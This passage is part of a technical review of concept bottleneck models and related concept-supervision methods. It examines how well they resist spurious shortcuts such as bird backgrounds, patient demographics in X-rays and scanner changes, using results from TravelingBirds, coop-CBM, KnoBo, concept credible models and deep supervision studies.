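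The independent model's errors can be traced to its concept detector. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the majority vote gives each species in CUB, the original bird dataset, its own combination of concepts. A linear layer can tell 200 different combinations of yes-or-no values apart perfectly, so a label predictor that received the correct concepts could name every species. The concept set is therefore complete, and the relation of concepts to species is the same in training and test, so two of the argument's five premises hold by construction.

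The joint model's label error was about 4 percentage points lower than the independent model's on the original photographs, but no lower on swapped backgrounds. Letting the label loss influence the concept scores may have improved accuracy partly by adding information to the scores that was useful only when the backgrounds were unchanged.

Koh and colleagues claimed a benefit only for cases where accidental features of the training data correlate more strongly with the label than with the concepts. This is why they warned about arbitrary concept sets.

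### What the comparison leaves open

Koh and colleagues left the multitask model out of this test because it does not allow intervention, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the concept labels and how much from the bottleneck. If a multitask model had an error of around 48% on TravelingBirds, the concept labels would explain the whole gain. If its error were around 63%, the labels would help only when the prediction had to pass through the concepts.

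It is also unclear how much the gain depends on what the concepts mean. Since all birds of a species share the same concept labels, the labels only add information about how species are grouped. A useful control would replace each concept with an arbitrary group of the same number of species. Each group would be as weakly tied to any one background as the concept it replaced, but its members would have no visible feature in common. If these groups gave the same gain, the gain would not depend on what the concepts mean. Koh and colleagues do not report such a control.

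The detectors seem to do more than recognise the named features. Saralajew and colleagues compared the majority labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement was only about 84% even among the annotations that the crowdworkers had marked as most certain. Some disagreements are annotators' mistakes, but many arise because a leg or tail is out of sight, or because a bird does not look like most of its species. A detector that reported only what each picture showed would disagree with the majority labels far more often than the detectors did on TravelingBirds, where they disagreed 7% of the time. The detectors must have been filling in typical features of a species from other cues, which probably came from the bird, since the backgrounds were misleading.

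Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from each image's original concept annotations alone. The best reached 37.5% accuracy. The researchers do not treat this as a strict upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and an image model can detect finer differences than yes-or-no labels record. Still, the bottleneck models identified 50% to 52% of the birds on swapped backgrounds, so these models probably used more information about the birds than the named concepts convey.

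The composites are also artificial because TravelingBirds changes only the scene behind a cut-out bird, whereas photographs of a species in a new habitat usually differ in light, pose and distance as well. Real training sets also tend to contain some exceptions to the usual pairing of species and place, and even a few would make learning the bird's features useful for reducing an end-to-end model's training error.

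### Later results without a strict bottleneck

Two later papers lowered the error on TravelingBirds with different methods. The model in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, then picks the concepts and label that best fit the image. It got 58.4% of the labels and 94.5% of the concepts right, compared with at most 51.8% and 93.1% for Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks. But it is not a strict bottleneck, because part of its score links the image directly to the label. It also used a different image network, ResNet101, and the paper copied the older models' figures instead of rerunning them, so some of the improvement may come from the network.

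*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) used no concept labels. It added small modules to an image network to select which regions of a picture to keep, and the network classified the picture from those regions alone. The modules learned from the species labels, with a penalty that pushed the share of regions kept towards a target. The unmodified network, ConvNeXt-tiny, identified 59.5% of the birds on swapped backgrounds. With the modules, accuracy rose to 77.4% for a target of 25% of the regions and to 71.0% for a target of 35%.

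ConvNeXt-tiny is a newer network than Inception-v3, so these results are not a controlled comparison with concept supervision. Without masks or concepts, ConvNeXt-tiny had an error of 40.5%, about 22 points below that of Koh and colleagues' end-to-end model. That difference is larger than the reduction from adding concepts in their experiment, which was at most 14.5 points. It is unknown whether concept labels would still help a network whose error is already 40.5%.

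### Coloured backgrounds and coop-CBM

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, tested more kinds of concept model on a similar shift. They also proposed a new one, the cooperative concept bottleneck model or coop-CBM, which combines a multitask model with a bottleneck. The network has one output layer for the concepts and another, h, for a provisional label. A label predictor then computes the final label from the predicted concepts alone. In the notation used above, training minimises

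L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + 0.01·L_C(g(x), c) + 0.01·L_Y(h(x), y).

Since g and h share every layer except their last, the provisional label makes the shared features more useful for telling species apart. The final prediction still passes through the concepts, so a person can intervene on them.

They also added a term called the concept orthogonal loss, which acts on the last layer that g and h share. It compares the feature vectors of pairs of images in a training batch, using cosine similarity. If s_same is the similarity between images that have the same value for a concept, and s_diff is the similarity between images that have different values, the loss is

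(1 − s_same) + μ·|s_diff|,

where μ sets the balance between the two parts. The aim is to make the features for "black wing" similar across birds that have one and unrelated to those of birds that do not. But all the concepts share one feature vector, so two birds that agree on most concepts and differ on the rest are pulled together and pushed apart at once. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge this conflict. They suggest that the network resolves it by learning many specialised features, few of which are active for any one image. On the original photographs, the loss raised coop-CBM's concept accuracy from 93.9% to 97.3% and its label accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%.

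Their background test placed cut-out birds on flat colours instead of scenes. They gave each species a random colour, which appeared behind 80% of its training images. One test set kept that proportion, and the other reduced it to 30%. All their models used the full list of 312 attributes rather than the 112 that Koh and colleagues used. In a second test, models classified faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as male or female. Blond hair was correlated with being female in the training set, and the shifted test set contained more blond men. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

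| Model | Birds, same colours | Birds, changed colours | Faces, same hair pattern | Faces, changed hair pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 86.9% | 27.7% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1% | 30.9% | 93.8% | 76.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2% | 30.8% | 93.8% | 76.1% |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6% | 32.9% | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| Autoregressive bottleneck | 82.6% | 33.6% | 95.9% | 79.7% |
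| Concept embedding model | 84.0% | 34.0% | 95.2% | 81.0% |
| Coop-CBM | 84.9% | 35.4% | 95.4% | 81.3% |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 85.8% | 36.2% | 95.9% | 82.0% |

(An autoregressive bottleneck predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.)

On birds, every concept model beat the end-to-end model when the colours changed, which agrees with the result on TravelingBirds, although the margins were smaller. The independent and sequential bottlenecks led by about 3 points, while the reported variation was between 2 and 3 points for each model. Only the larger leads, such as the 8.5 points of coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss, clearly exceed this variation.

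All the accuracies on changed colours are also very low. A classifier that used only the colour could get about 80% of the birds right on the first test set and 30% on the second. The end-to-end model scored slightly less than that on the second. Coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss scored 36.2%, so if it got every bird on its training colour right, it identified only about 9% of the others. Concept supervision reduced the models' reliance on colour, but most of it remained.

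The models did worse here than on TravelingBirds, which is odd because the link between species and background had no exceptions in the TravelingBirds training data. The reason is probably that a flat colour is much easier to learn than a category of place, whose photographs all look different.

On faces, the independent and sequential bottlenecks were no better than the end-to-end model under the shift, though the other concept models were about 3 to 6 points better. Blond hair is one of the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, so a bottleneck that takes its concepts from that list may have this spurious feature among its inputs, as the Waterbirds model did with "lake" and "sea". That would explain why the independent and sequential models failed, but not why the joint one succeeded.

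Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also tested three bottlenecks on the coloured birds that did not learn their concepts from the human labels. Two were post-hoc and one was label-free, and all three used CLIP or a similar pre-trained model. They scored between 32.1% and 33.8%, about the same as the joint bottleneck, which used 312 human-labelled concepts. A gain of this size therefore did not require human concept labels, though the pre-trained models may have contributed to it.

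The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers corrupted the bird photographs with noise, blur, snow and similar effects. The end-to-end model averaged 63.3%, the three standard bottlenecks 61.8% to 63.4%, and coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss 64.9%. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the concept values instead of the images, and varied its strength between groups of 20 species so that the noise gave a clue to the species. Coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss again scored highest, at 72.7%, but it lost 11.4 points from its normal accuracy, compared with 6.3 for the independent bottleneck. An end-to-end model has no concept labels to corrupt, and its normal accuracy of 82.3% was higher than the accuracy of any concept model under this noise.

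In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently tested coop-CBM alongside other concept models. They trained the models on the original bird photographs and tested them on birds with random backgrounds, the shuffled backgrounds of TravelingBirds, and plain black backgrounds. On the original photographs, coop-CBM was 79.1% accurate, compared with 74.2% for a standard bottleneck. Most of that lead disappeared on the three altered sets, where coop-CBM scored 59.5%, 59.1% and 61.3%, respectively, and the standard bottleneck scored about 59% on each.

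The black backgrounds are the most informative of the three because they contain no scene that could suggest the wrong species. The standard bottleneck still lost 15 points on them. Either it relied on natural surroundings despite its concept labels, or cut-out birds look unusual enough to cause detector errors. Cai and colleagues did not test an end-to-end model, which might have lost more.

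## Chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans

Unedited medical images pose much the same problem as cuckoos pasted into coffee shops. A hospital may X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and a network trained there can learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Medicine also has ready-made concepts, because radiologists describe images in terms of findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and base their diagnoses on them.

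### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, first measured how much a network can infer about a patient from an X-ray. They used AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a group of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, networks identified sex with an AUROC of 0.96, a pacemaker with 0.97 and a body mass index of 30 or more with 0.91. Race was harder, at 0.66. In two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the AUROC for sex was 1.00.

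The researchers then chose training patients so that one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, and tested on patients in whom the two were unrelated. When the attribute was sex, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.78 after training on patients without the match. On CheXpert the figures were 0.63 and 0.82.

Their remedy works much like a sequential bottleneck, though it uses no named concepts. They first train a network to diagnose pneumonia, using patients among whom pneumonia is unrelated to the attribute. They then freeze everything except the last layer and train that layer to diagnose heart failure from the skewed data. Clinicians look for some of the same signs in both conditions, so features learned for one should help with the other. The last layer has only about a thousand weights, which can combine existing features but cannot create new ones for sex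 or age.

The table gives the AUROC for heart failure when each attribute matched it perfectly in training. All the networks had some pre-training on ordinary photographs.

| Training | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on skewed data | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Pre-training on public X-rays, then all layers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
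| Pre-training on public X-rays, then last layer only | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Public X-rays, then pneumonia, then last layer only | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Pre-training on public X-rays accounts for most of the improvement on race and pacemakers, while freezing the features matters most for body mass index. The pneumonia task adds at most 0.06. The test set had only 111 patients, and most of the confidence intervals extend about 0.1 in either direction, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

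Jabbour and colleagues also checked how well each model's heart-failure score predicted the attribute itself. A model that ignored sex would get about 0.5 on this measure, since sex and heart failure were unrelated in the test set. Ordinary training gave 0.92 and the full remedy 0.84, so most of the reliance on sex remained. Features useful for detecting pneumonia evidently still carry information about sex.

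Freezing the features seems to help. A multitask network that learned pneumonia and heart failure together scored 0.76 for age, 0.65 for sex and 0.70 for body mass index, all below the frozen network, though it did about as well on race and pacemakers. A multitask network can still learn extra features that serve only the skewed task. The second task was another diagnosis, so these results are only indirect evidence about multitask training on concepts.

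A further experiment used the strength of a blurring filter as the shortcut, so the researchers could use the same patients throughout. When the difference in blur was easy to detect, ordinary training scored 0.53 and the remedy 0.69, compared with 0.82 for a network trained without the skew. The researchers then made pneumonia correlate with the blur as well. The remedy still worked when this correlation was weak, but its advantage nearly vanished as the correlation approached 1 or −1, except when the blur was hard to detect. The same risk applies to concept detectors if their training labels are strongly correlated with the shortcut.

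### Keeping information that the concepts omit

A bottleneck built from known findings omits any useful sign that nobody listed. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that had learned to use a "saber sheath trachea", a deformed windpipe, as a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The sign is relevant, but most clinicians would probably leave it out if asked which features a model should use. Concept credible models therefore let the image influence the label directly, but are discouraged from using this route for anything the concepts already explain.

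Suppose the label in a regression problem is C + U, where C is a known concept and U is a useful feature missing from the concept list, and a shortcut S equals C throughout training. Every predictor of the form (1 − t)C + U + tS then fits the training data perfectly. Choosing the smallest weights gives t = 0.5, which moves half of the concept's weight to the shortcut. A pure bottleneck predicts only from C, so it avoids the shortcut but also loses U.

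The simpler of their two designs, CCM RES, trains a bottleneck, freezes it, and then trains a second network to predict the bottleneck's error from the image. In the example, C already accounts for everything that S could explain, so the second network needs only U. The method fails if U and S are correlated, because S then helps to predict the error.

CCM EYE trains both routes at once. Its prediction is θ_c·f_c(x) + θ_x·f_x(x), where f_c(x) holds the concepts, f_x(x) holds features from an ordinary network, and the θs are weights. Training minimises the label loss plus λ times the penalty

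‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²).

Here ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the image features, and ‖θ_c‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the concepts. The image-feature weights appear in both terms and the concept weights only in the second, so moving weight from S to C lowers the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 2.41 at t = 0. The researchers set λ to the largest value at which validation accuracy is not statistically worse than an ordinary model's.

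The argument for these models assumes that changing the shortcut does not change the concept values, and that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the concepts are known. The first assumption is close to the premise that concept detectors stay accurate under shift. Wang and colleagues designed their bird experiment so that it held. The shortcut was the amount of random noise in a photograph. They trained the detectors on images where noise had no link to the concepts, then linked noise to species, through the concepts, in the main training set.

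| Model | Accuracy with noise linked to species | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The bottleneck lost no accuracy when the noise disappeared, but with the noise present it was about 4 points less accurate than the end-to-end model. Giving a model both the concepts and the image removed most of the end-to-end model's drop in accuracy, and the penalty removed nearly all the rest. When the researchers trained the detectors on data with the same link between noise and species, the two credible models outperformed the others until the concepts were extremely corrupted.

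Their X-ray experiment was harder. Models had to detect pulmonary edema, which is excess fluid in the lungs, after training on patients among whom edema had a correlation of 0.65 with being male. In place of named concepts, the researchers used 2,048 features from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, a related condition that was almost uncorrelated with sex. They varied the test correlation from 1 to −1. CCM EYE did consistently better than the alternatives, but every model got much worse as the correlation approached −1. Wang and colleagues explain that sex carried information about edema that the heart features lacked, which violates the second assumption. Because the 2,048 features have no names, the experiment is closer to Jabbour and colleagues' remedy than to a test of concept supervision.

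### KnoBo: concepts from medical documents

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested named concepts on a much wider range of medical shifts. The researchers suspected that standard image networks are poorly suited to medical images even before training. On five sets of ordinary photographs, a linear classifier averaged 30.7% when given the outputs of an untrained network and 16.0% when given raw pixels. On X-rays, it scored 50.6% with the network's outputs and 53.2% with raw pixels. The network's architecture helped with photographs but not with X-rays, so the researchers proposed using medical knowledge to make up for this.

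The KnoBo system starts by searching 5.5 million articles from the medical database PubMed for the names of the diseases. GPT-4 reads the ten best matches for each name and writes yes-or-no questions that a person could answer from an image, such as "Is there lung opacity?" The questions must not name the disease. The system then uses each new question as a search query to generate more questions, until it has about 200, and keeps the 150 that its detectors learn best.

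For each detector, a smaller language model classifies 2,000 radiology reports from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplies the X-rays, by whether they imply that the finding is present. These labels are used to train the detector, a logistic classifier on features from a version of CLIP that Yang and colleagues had adapted to medical images. The X-ray concept labels therefore come indirectly from radiologists. There is no comparable set of reports for skin lesions, so GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, generated descriptions of 56,590 pictures, and the skin concept labels involve no human annotation.

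The label predictor is linear. A language model decides in advance whether each concept should count for or against each class, and training minimises

L = L_CE + (1/(N·N_C))·‖tanh(W) − W_prior‖₁,

where L_CE is the usual classification loss, W contains the weights, N is the number of classes and N_C is the number of concepts. Each entry of W_prior is +1 or −1, and tanh squeezes the weights into the same range. The second term is smallest when every weight has the expected sign and is large. With two classes and 150 concepts, a single weight can add at most 2/300 to the loss, so strong evidence in the training data can still overrule the prior on any one concept.

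Unlike the detectors in TravelingBirds, KnoBo's concept detectors learn from a separate dataset, in which the researchers did not tie the labels to a spurious feature. Only the label predictor learns from the confounded data. This makes it much easier to satisfy the premise that concepts are less closely tied to the spurious feature.

### Ten confounded datasets

Yang and colleagues built five X-ray datasets and five skin datasets, each with two classes. The X-ray tasks were to distinguish atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) from effusion (fluid around the lung), or images with findings from those without. The skin tasks were to distinguish benign lesions from malignant ones. In training, all the images of one class came from one group of patients, and all those of the other class came from another group. At test time, each class came from the other group. As with the swapped bird backgrounds,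 this reversal is strictly covariate shift only where the image determines the diagnosis.

A classifier that used only the group would score 100% with the training pattern and 0% with the reversed one. The end-to-end model in the table is a vision transformer, pre-trained on the same medical images as KnoBo and then fully fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Images and groups | End-to-end, training pattern | End-to-end, reversed | KnoBo, training pattern | KnoBo, reversed |
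|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: male or female | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| X-ray: aged up to 30, or 60 and over | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray: standing or lying down | 99.7% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: white or Black | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| X-ray: NIH or CheXpert collection | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
| Skin: male or female | 92.0% | 69.0% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
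| Skin: aged up to 30, or 70 and over | 95.0% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: head or extremities | 94.8% | 38.3% | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Skin: light or dark skin | 96.9% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Skin: Barcelona or Vienna hospital | 99.2% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

KnoBo was more accurate on all ten reversed sets. The reported average gains are 41.8 percentage points on X-rays (from 17.0% to 58.8%) and 22.9 points on skin lesions (from 47.6% to 70.5%). The 70.5% appears to be a mistake, since it is the average of only the first four skin datasets. The average of all five is 71.9%, which makes the gain 24.3 points.

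These gains are large in good part because the test is severe. If the group were unrelated to the diagnosis at test time, half of the patients would fit the training pattern and half would fit the reversed one, so a model's expected accuracy would be the average of its scores on the two patterns. KnoBo's lead would then be about 17 points on X-rays and 7 on skin lesions.

KnoBo also scored below the 50% expected from guessing on two of the reversed X-ray sets and barely above it on a third. Its label predictor receives only the answers to 150 medical questions, so those answers must have contained information about the patient's age and position. This can happen even when the detectors work properly, because some findings are more common in older people. Position can also cause detector errors, because X-rays of patients lying down are taken from front to back, which makes the heart look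 larger.

Some question lists may have included questions about the confounder itself. Two medical students reviewed samples from the lists that Yang and colleagues generated. They judged some questions irrelevant, including whether a lesion was on the surface of the extremities and whether it involved the face and scalp. Both questions concern body site, the confounder on which KnoBo did worst among the skin datasets.

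### Where KnoBo's gain comes from

The fine-tuned transformer is a weak baseline: of the seven models tested, it has the lowest average accuracy on the reversed sets. The next table adds three models that share its pre-training. The linear probe leaves the transformer's features unchanged. Language-shaped learning (LSL) first adjusts the features so that an image's features match the text of the concepts it contains, using the same concept labels that train KnoBo's detectors. It then fits a linear classifier to the adjusted features, so it has concept supervision without a bottleneck. PCBM-h uses KnoBo's concepts, scored by CLIP, and a second predictor that bypasses them. The "ordinary" columns show averages over five other datasets per image type, with no confounder added.

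| Model | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end transformer | 17.0% | 70.2% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 30.7% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| PCBM-h | 30.6% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| LSL | 55.1% | 67.0% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| KnoBo | 58.8% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |

All five models were pre-trained on medical images, so that pre-training cannot explain KnoBo's lead. On X-rays, freezing the features improves results by about 14 points, adding concept labels by another 24, and predicting through the concepts, with the weight prior, by only about 4, so most of the gain appears without a bottleneck. On skin lesions, the same steps add about 5, 7 and 13 points.

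Most of KnoBo's average lead over LSL came from the two datasets where the groups were image sources (the NIH and CheXpert collections in one, hospitals in Barcelona and Vienna in the other). It led by 20.5 and 49.6 points on these. On the other eight its average lead was under 2 points, and on X-rays grouped by age it was 15 points behind. A hospital's equipment and image processing probably leave traces that are easier to detect in hundreds of general-purpose features than in 150 answers about medical findings. Sex and age affect the findings themselves, so a bottleneck does less to exclude them.

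LSL is the closest these experiments come to the multitask model that Koh and colleagues left out of their TravelingBirds experiments, but it is an imperfect control. It lacks the weight prior, and its accuracy on ordinary X-rays is 7 points below the linear probe's, which suggests that adjusting the features also discarded useful information. A better way of training on the same labels might have narrowed or closed the gap to KnoBo.

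Yang and colleagues also removed parts of KnoBo and measured the effect with an overall score, in which accuracy on the reversed sets has a weight of one quarter. Replacing the trained detectors with CLIP's text-matching scores lowered the overall score from 73.7 to 69.9 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 on skin lesions. The detectors therefore needed labelled examples as well as concept names, but not very many. With 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000, the X-ray score was still 72.1.

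Removing the weight prior lowered the score to 71.7 on X-rays and 78.1 on skin lesions. If the whole X-ray drop came from the reversed sets, the score on those sets would have fallen by about 8 points, which is more than KnoBo's lead over LSL. The prior may therefore account for that lead on X-rays, but it can explain little of the lead on skin lesions.

The medical documents made little difference, presumably because GPT-4 had already learned much of the material. When it wrote the questions without consulting any documents, the average of the training-pattern and reversed accuracies was 72.9% on X-rays and 78.4% on skin lesions, compared with 74.3% and 78.3% when it used PubMed. Questions drawn from textbooks did slightly worse than those written without documents.

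KnoBo's robustness came with little loss in performance on ordinary X-rays, where it scored 0.7 points below the linear probe, but on ordinary skin images it scored 6.2 points below the fine-tuned transformer. Yang and colleagues blame the quality of the machine-written skin descriptions. They add that another group's X-ray bottleneck also did well under shift, but with a severe loss of accuracy on images like those it was trained on.

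### A retinal model that was easier to repair

All the shifts so far involve a shortcut that worked on the training data. A model can also make errors without a shortcut, because images from a new scanner look different. The same can happen with images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with optical coherence tomography, which produces three-dimensional scans of the retina.

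Their system has two stages. A segmentation network labels the tissue at each point of the scan, producing several alternative maps to account for ambiguous regions. A classification network then uses only these maps to estimate the probability of each diagnosis and how urgently the patient needs a specialist. After training on 14,884 scans, the system made referral decisions as well as or better than experts on a range of sight-threatening diseases. The maps play the same role as concepts in a bottleneck, but are far more detailed than a list of yes-or-no findings because they also record where each tissue lies and how thick it is.

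The system made many more referral errors on scans from a different type of device. Retraining the segmentation network on labelled scans from the new device, while leaving the classification network unchanged, restored referral accuracy. In terms of the error bound given earlier, the new device increased the concept error ‖g(x) − c‖, but the rule from tissue to referral remained correct. The segmentation network depended heavily on the device, so the tissue map is independent of the device, as De Fauw and colleagues describe it, only when the map is correct.

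So the system was not robust to the new scanner, but it was probably easier to repair than an end-to-end model would have been. Retraining the first stage requires scans with the tissues marked, which specialists can produce as soon as the new machine is running. Retraining an end-to-end model would normally require new scans with confirmed diagnoses, including enough examples of the rarer diseases. The intermediate maps may also make the fault easier to find, because a specialist can see on a map that the tissue boundaries are wrong. De Fauw and colleagues present the benefit as quicker transfer to other devices.

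Such a repair depends on someone noticing the problem and labelling new data. It would not help a classifier that had learned a wrong rule from correct maps, for instance because, in the training set, one disease happened to be common only among patients with thin retinas.

### Bottlenecks that follow a radiologist's rules

More recent clinical concept bottleneck models incorporate more expert knowledge, but they have seldom been tested on shifts as severe as those used to test KnoBo. Pang, Ke and colleagues tested one such method on two medical image datasets in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), and a conference reviewer highlighted the method's improvement on out-of-domain data.

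Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reverse the usual direction of the label predictor. Diseases cause findings, so their model, XpertCausal, learns how likely each finding is given each disease and works backwards. A radiologist marked the link between each of 11 findings and six labels, such as pneumonia and cardiac failure, as strong, weak or absent. The probability that finding k is present is

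P(c_k = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λ_k)·∏(1 − η_jk),

where the product runs over the diseases j that the patient has, η_jk is the strength of the link, and λ_k allows for findings with no listed cause. If pneumonia produces opacities with strength 0.7 and cardiac failure with strength 0.3, and λ is 0.05, a patient with both has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.80. Training adjusts the strengths, but links that the radiologist marked as absent stay at zero. This is a stricter constraint than KnoBo's prior, which training data can overrule. To make a diagnosis, the model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of diseases.

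On MIMIC-CXR, XpertCausal had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version without the radiologist's constraints on which links it could learn, 0.736 for an ordinary bottleneck with a decision tree, and 0.683 for an end-to-end network. The unconstrained version learned a link, with a strength of 0.46, from a collapsed lung to an "unremarkable" X-ray, perhaps because reports of a collapsed lung tend to describe everything else as unremarkable. Such a link reflects how doctors write reports and could easily fail at another hospital, so there is reason to expect the radiologist's constraints to help under shift.

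Rafferty and colleagues have not yet tested robustness to covariate shift, because their training and test images came from the same collection. They leave other datasets to future work. They also extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same reports by matching phrases, which may favour models that predict one from the other. The design has a practical advantage under label shift. It stores how common each combination of diseases is separately from how diseases produce findings, so during a pneumonia outbreak a hospital could update the disease frequencies without retraining the part that links diseases to findings.

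## Concept labels as extra supervision without a bottleneck

On the confounded X-rays, a model with the same concept labels as KnoBo but no bottleneck had most of KnoBo's advantage over a linear probe. Researchers have also used concept labels without a bottleneck by applying the concept loss at different depths of a network, pre-training networks to predict auxiliary information, and penalising features that deviate from concept directions. Without a bottleneck, the final prediction can still use features that don't correspond to a named concept, so any gain in robustness has to come from the effect of the extra supervision on those features.

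### Supervising a network layer by layer

Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, trained a network to find 36 landmarks on a car, called keypoints, such as the bottom corners of the windshield. The network predicts the car's orientation first, then which keypoints are visible, then where the keypoints lie in three dimensions, and finally the position of each keypoint in the image, including those out of sight. Orientation largely determines which parts of a car are visible, and visibility gives a rough idea of the three-dimensional layout.

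The network has 25 convolutional layers. Four small output branches, placed at increasing depth, each predict one label, and training minimises a weighted sum of the four losses. As in a multitask model, the last branch computes keypoint positions from the network's features, not from the predicted orientation.

Few photographs come with such labels, but a graphics program can supply exact ones for the images it renders. Li and colleagues rendered 600,000 images from 3D models of 472 cars, placed them over real backgrounds, and tested the network on 2,040 photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset. The change from renderings to photographs is close to pure covariate shift, because the correct position of a windshield corner does not depend on which kind of image it appears in.

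The paper illustrates the idea with a tiny network, y = relu(w₂·relu(w₁x + b₁) + b₂), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the true values of (w₁, w₂, b₁, b₂) are (3, 1, −2, −7) and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, for which y is always 0. The values (1, 3, −1, −10) also fit these data, but at x = 4 and x = 5 they give 0 and 2 instead of 3 and 6. Labels for the inner unit, which should be 1, 4 and 7, rule this solution out. The paper gives these labels as 0, 0 and 1, which do not match its true model. Even the correct inner labels determine only w₁ and b₁. With w₂ = 1 and b₂ = −20, the network would still fit the training data but be wrong at x = 4 and x = 5.

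Their general argument counts solutions. Let H be the set of parameter settings with low training error, and F the subset of H that also has low error on new data. If training is equally likely to end anywhere in H, the chance of a good solution is

P = μ(F)/μ(H),

where μ measures the volume of a set. If F has a volume of 20 and H a volume of 100, P is 0.2. Suppose a concept loss on an early layer eliminates 60 units of bad solutions and no good ones. P then rises to 20/40 = 0.5.

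Li and colleagues assume that the label determines each concept, as "gull" determines "bird", and that a small label error implies a small concept error. A concept loss on the last layer therefore rules out no network that fits the labels, because the concepts can be computed from the network's label predictions. They argue that a concept loss on an earlier layer can rule out networks whose early features are unsuitable.

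But they also assume that the network's layers can approximate any function. A concept branch with that much capacity could reproduce the rest of the network, predict the label and convert it into the concept, so an early concept loss would not eliminate anything either. The benefit depends on the branch being too small to do this, as the branches they used probably were.

The argument also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and it ignores the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. That tendency is why networks learn to use backgrounds. Majority labels make each bird concept a function of the species, so the argument predicts no benefit from the multitask model, which the TravelingBirds comparison left out. There is little reason to trust that prediction, because concept labels are expected to help there by making the background harder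 to use.

### From rendered cars to photographs

The next table shows how often each network placed a keypoint no further from its true position than a tenth of the image's longer side. All four networks were trained on the same renderings.

| Supervision | Fully visible cars | Cars cut off by the image edge | Cars partly hidden by other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint positions in the image only | 88.4% | 62.6% | 72.4% |
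| All four labels at the last layer | 90.8% | 72.6% | 78.9% |
| Four labels at increasing depth | 93.1% | 78.5% | 82.9% |
| Four labels in reverse order | 30.4% | 29.7% | 22.8% |

Adding the labels at the last layer, which is ordinary multitask training, produced more than half of the total gain in each column. According to Li and colleagues' argument, this step should produce no gain. They acknowledge that their labels are not strict functions of one another, so each probably adds information that the others lack. Across all the photographs, accuracy was 80.6% with the labels at the last layer and 85.0% with the labels at increasing depth.

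The exact order mattered less than the last row suggests. Swapping visibility and three-dimensional position reduced overall accuracy only from 85.0% to 84.5%. Reversing the whole order reduced it to 25.6%, but this also moved the main task to the shallowest branch, leaving far fewer layers to compute the keypoint positions. That alone could explain much of the drop.

Multitask training did not help as consistently on PASCAL VOC, a more varied collection of photographs. On fully visible cars, accuracy was 76.7% with keypoint positions alone, 75.9% with all the labels at the last layer and 81.8% with the labels at successively deeper layers. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where the concept was which of 20 broad groups an object belonged to. Predicting the group from the last layer barely changed the error, from 23.31% to 23.26%, while predicting it from an earlier layer reduced the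 error to 22.46%. CIFAR-100 involved no shift, so supervising an earlier layer can improve accuracy even without one. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy on new renderings, which would show how much of the gain on photographs was specific to the shift.

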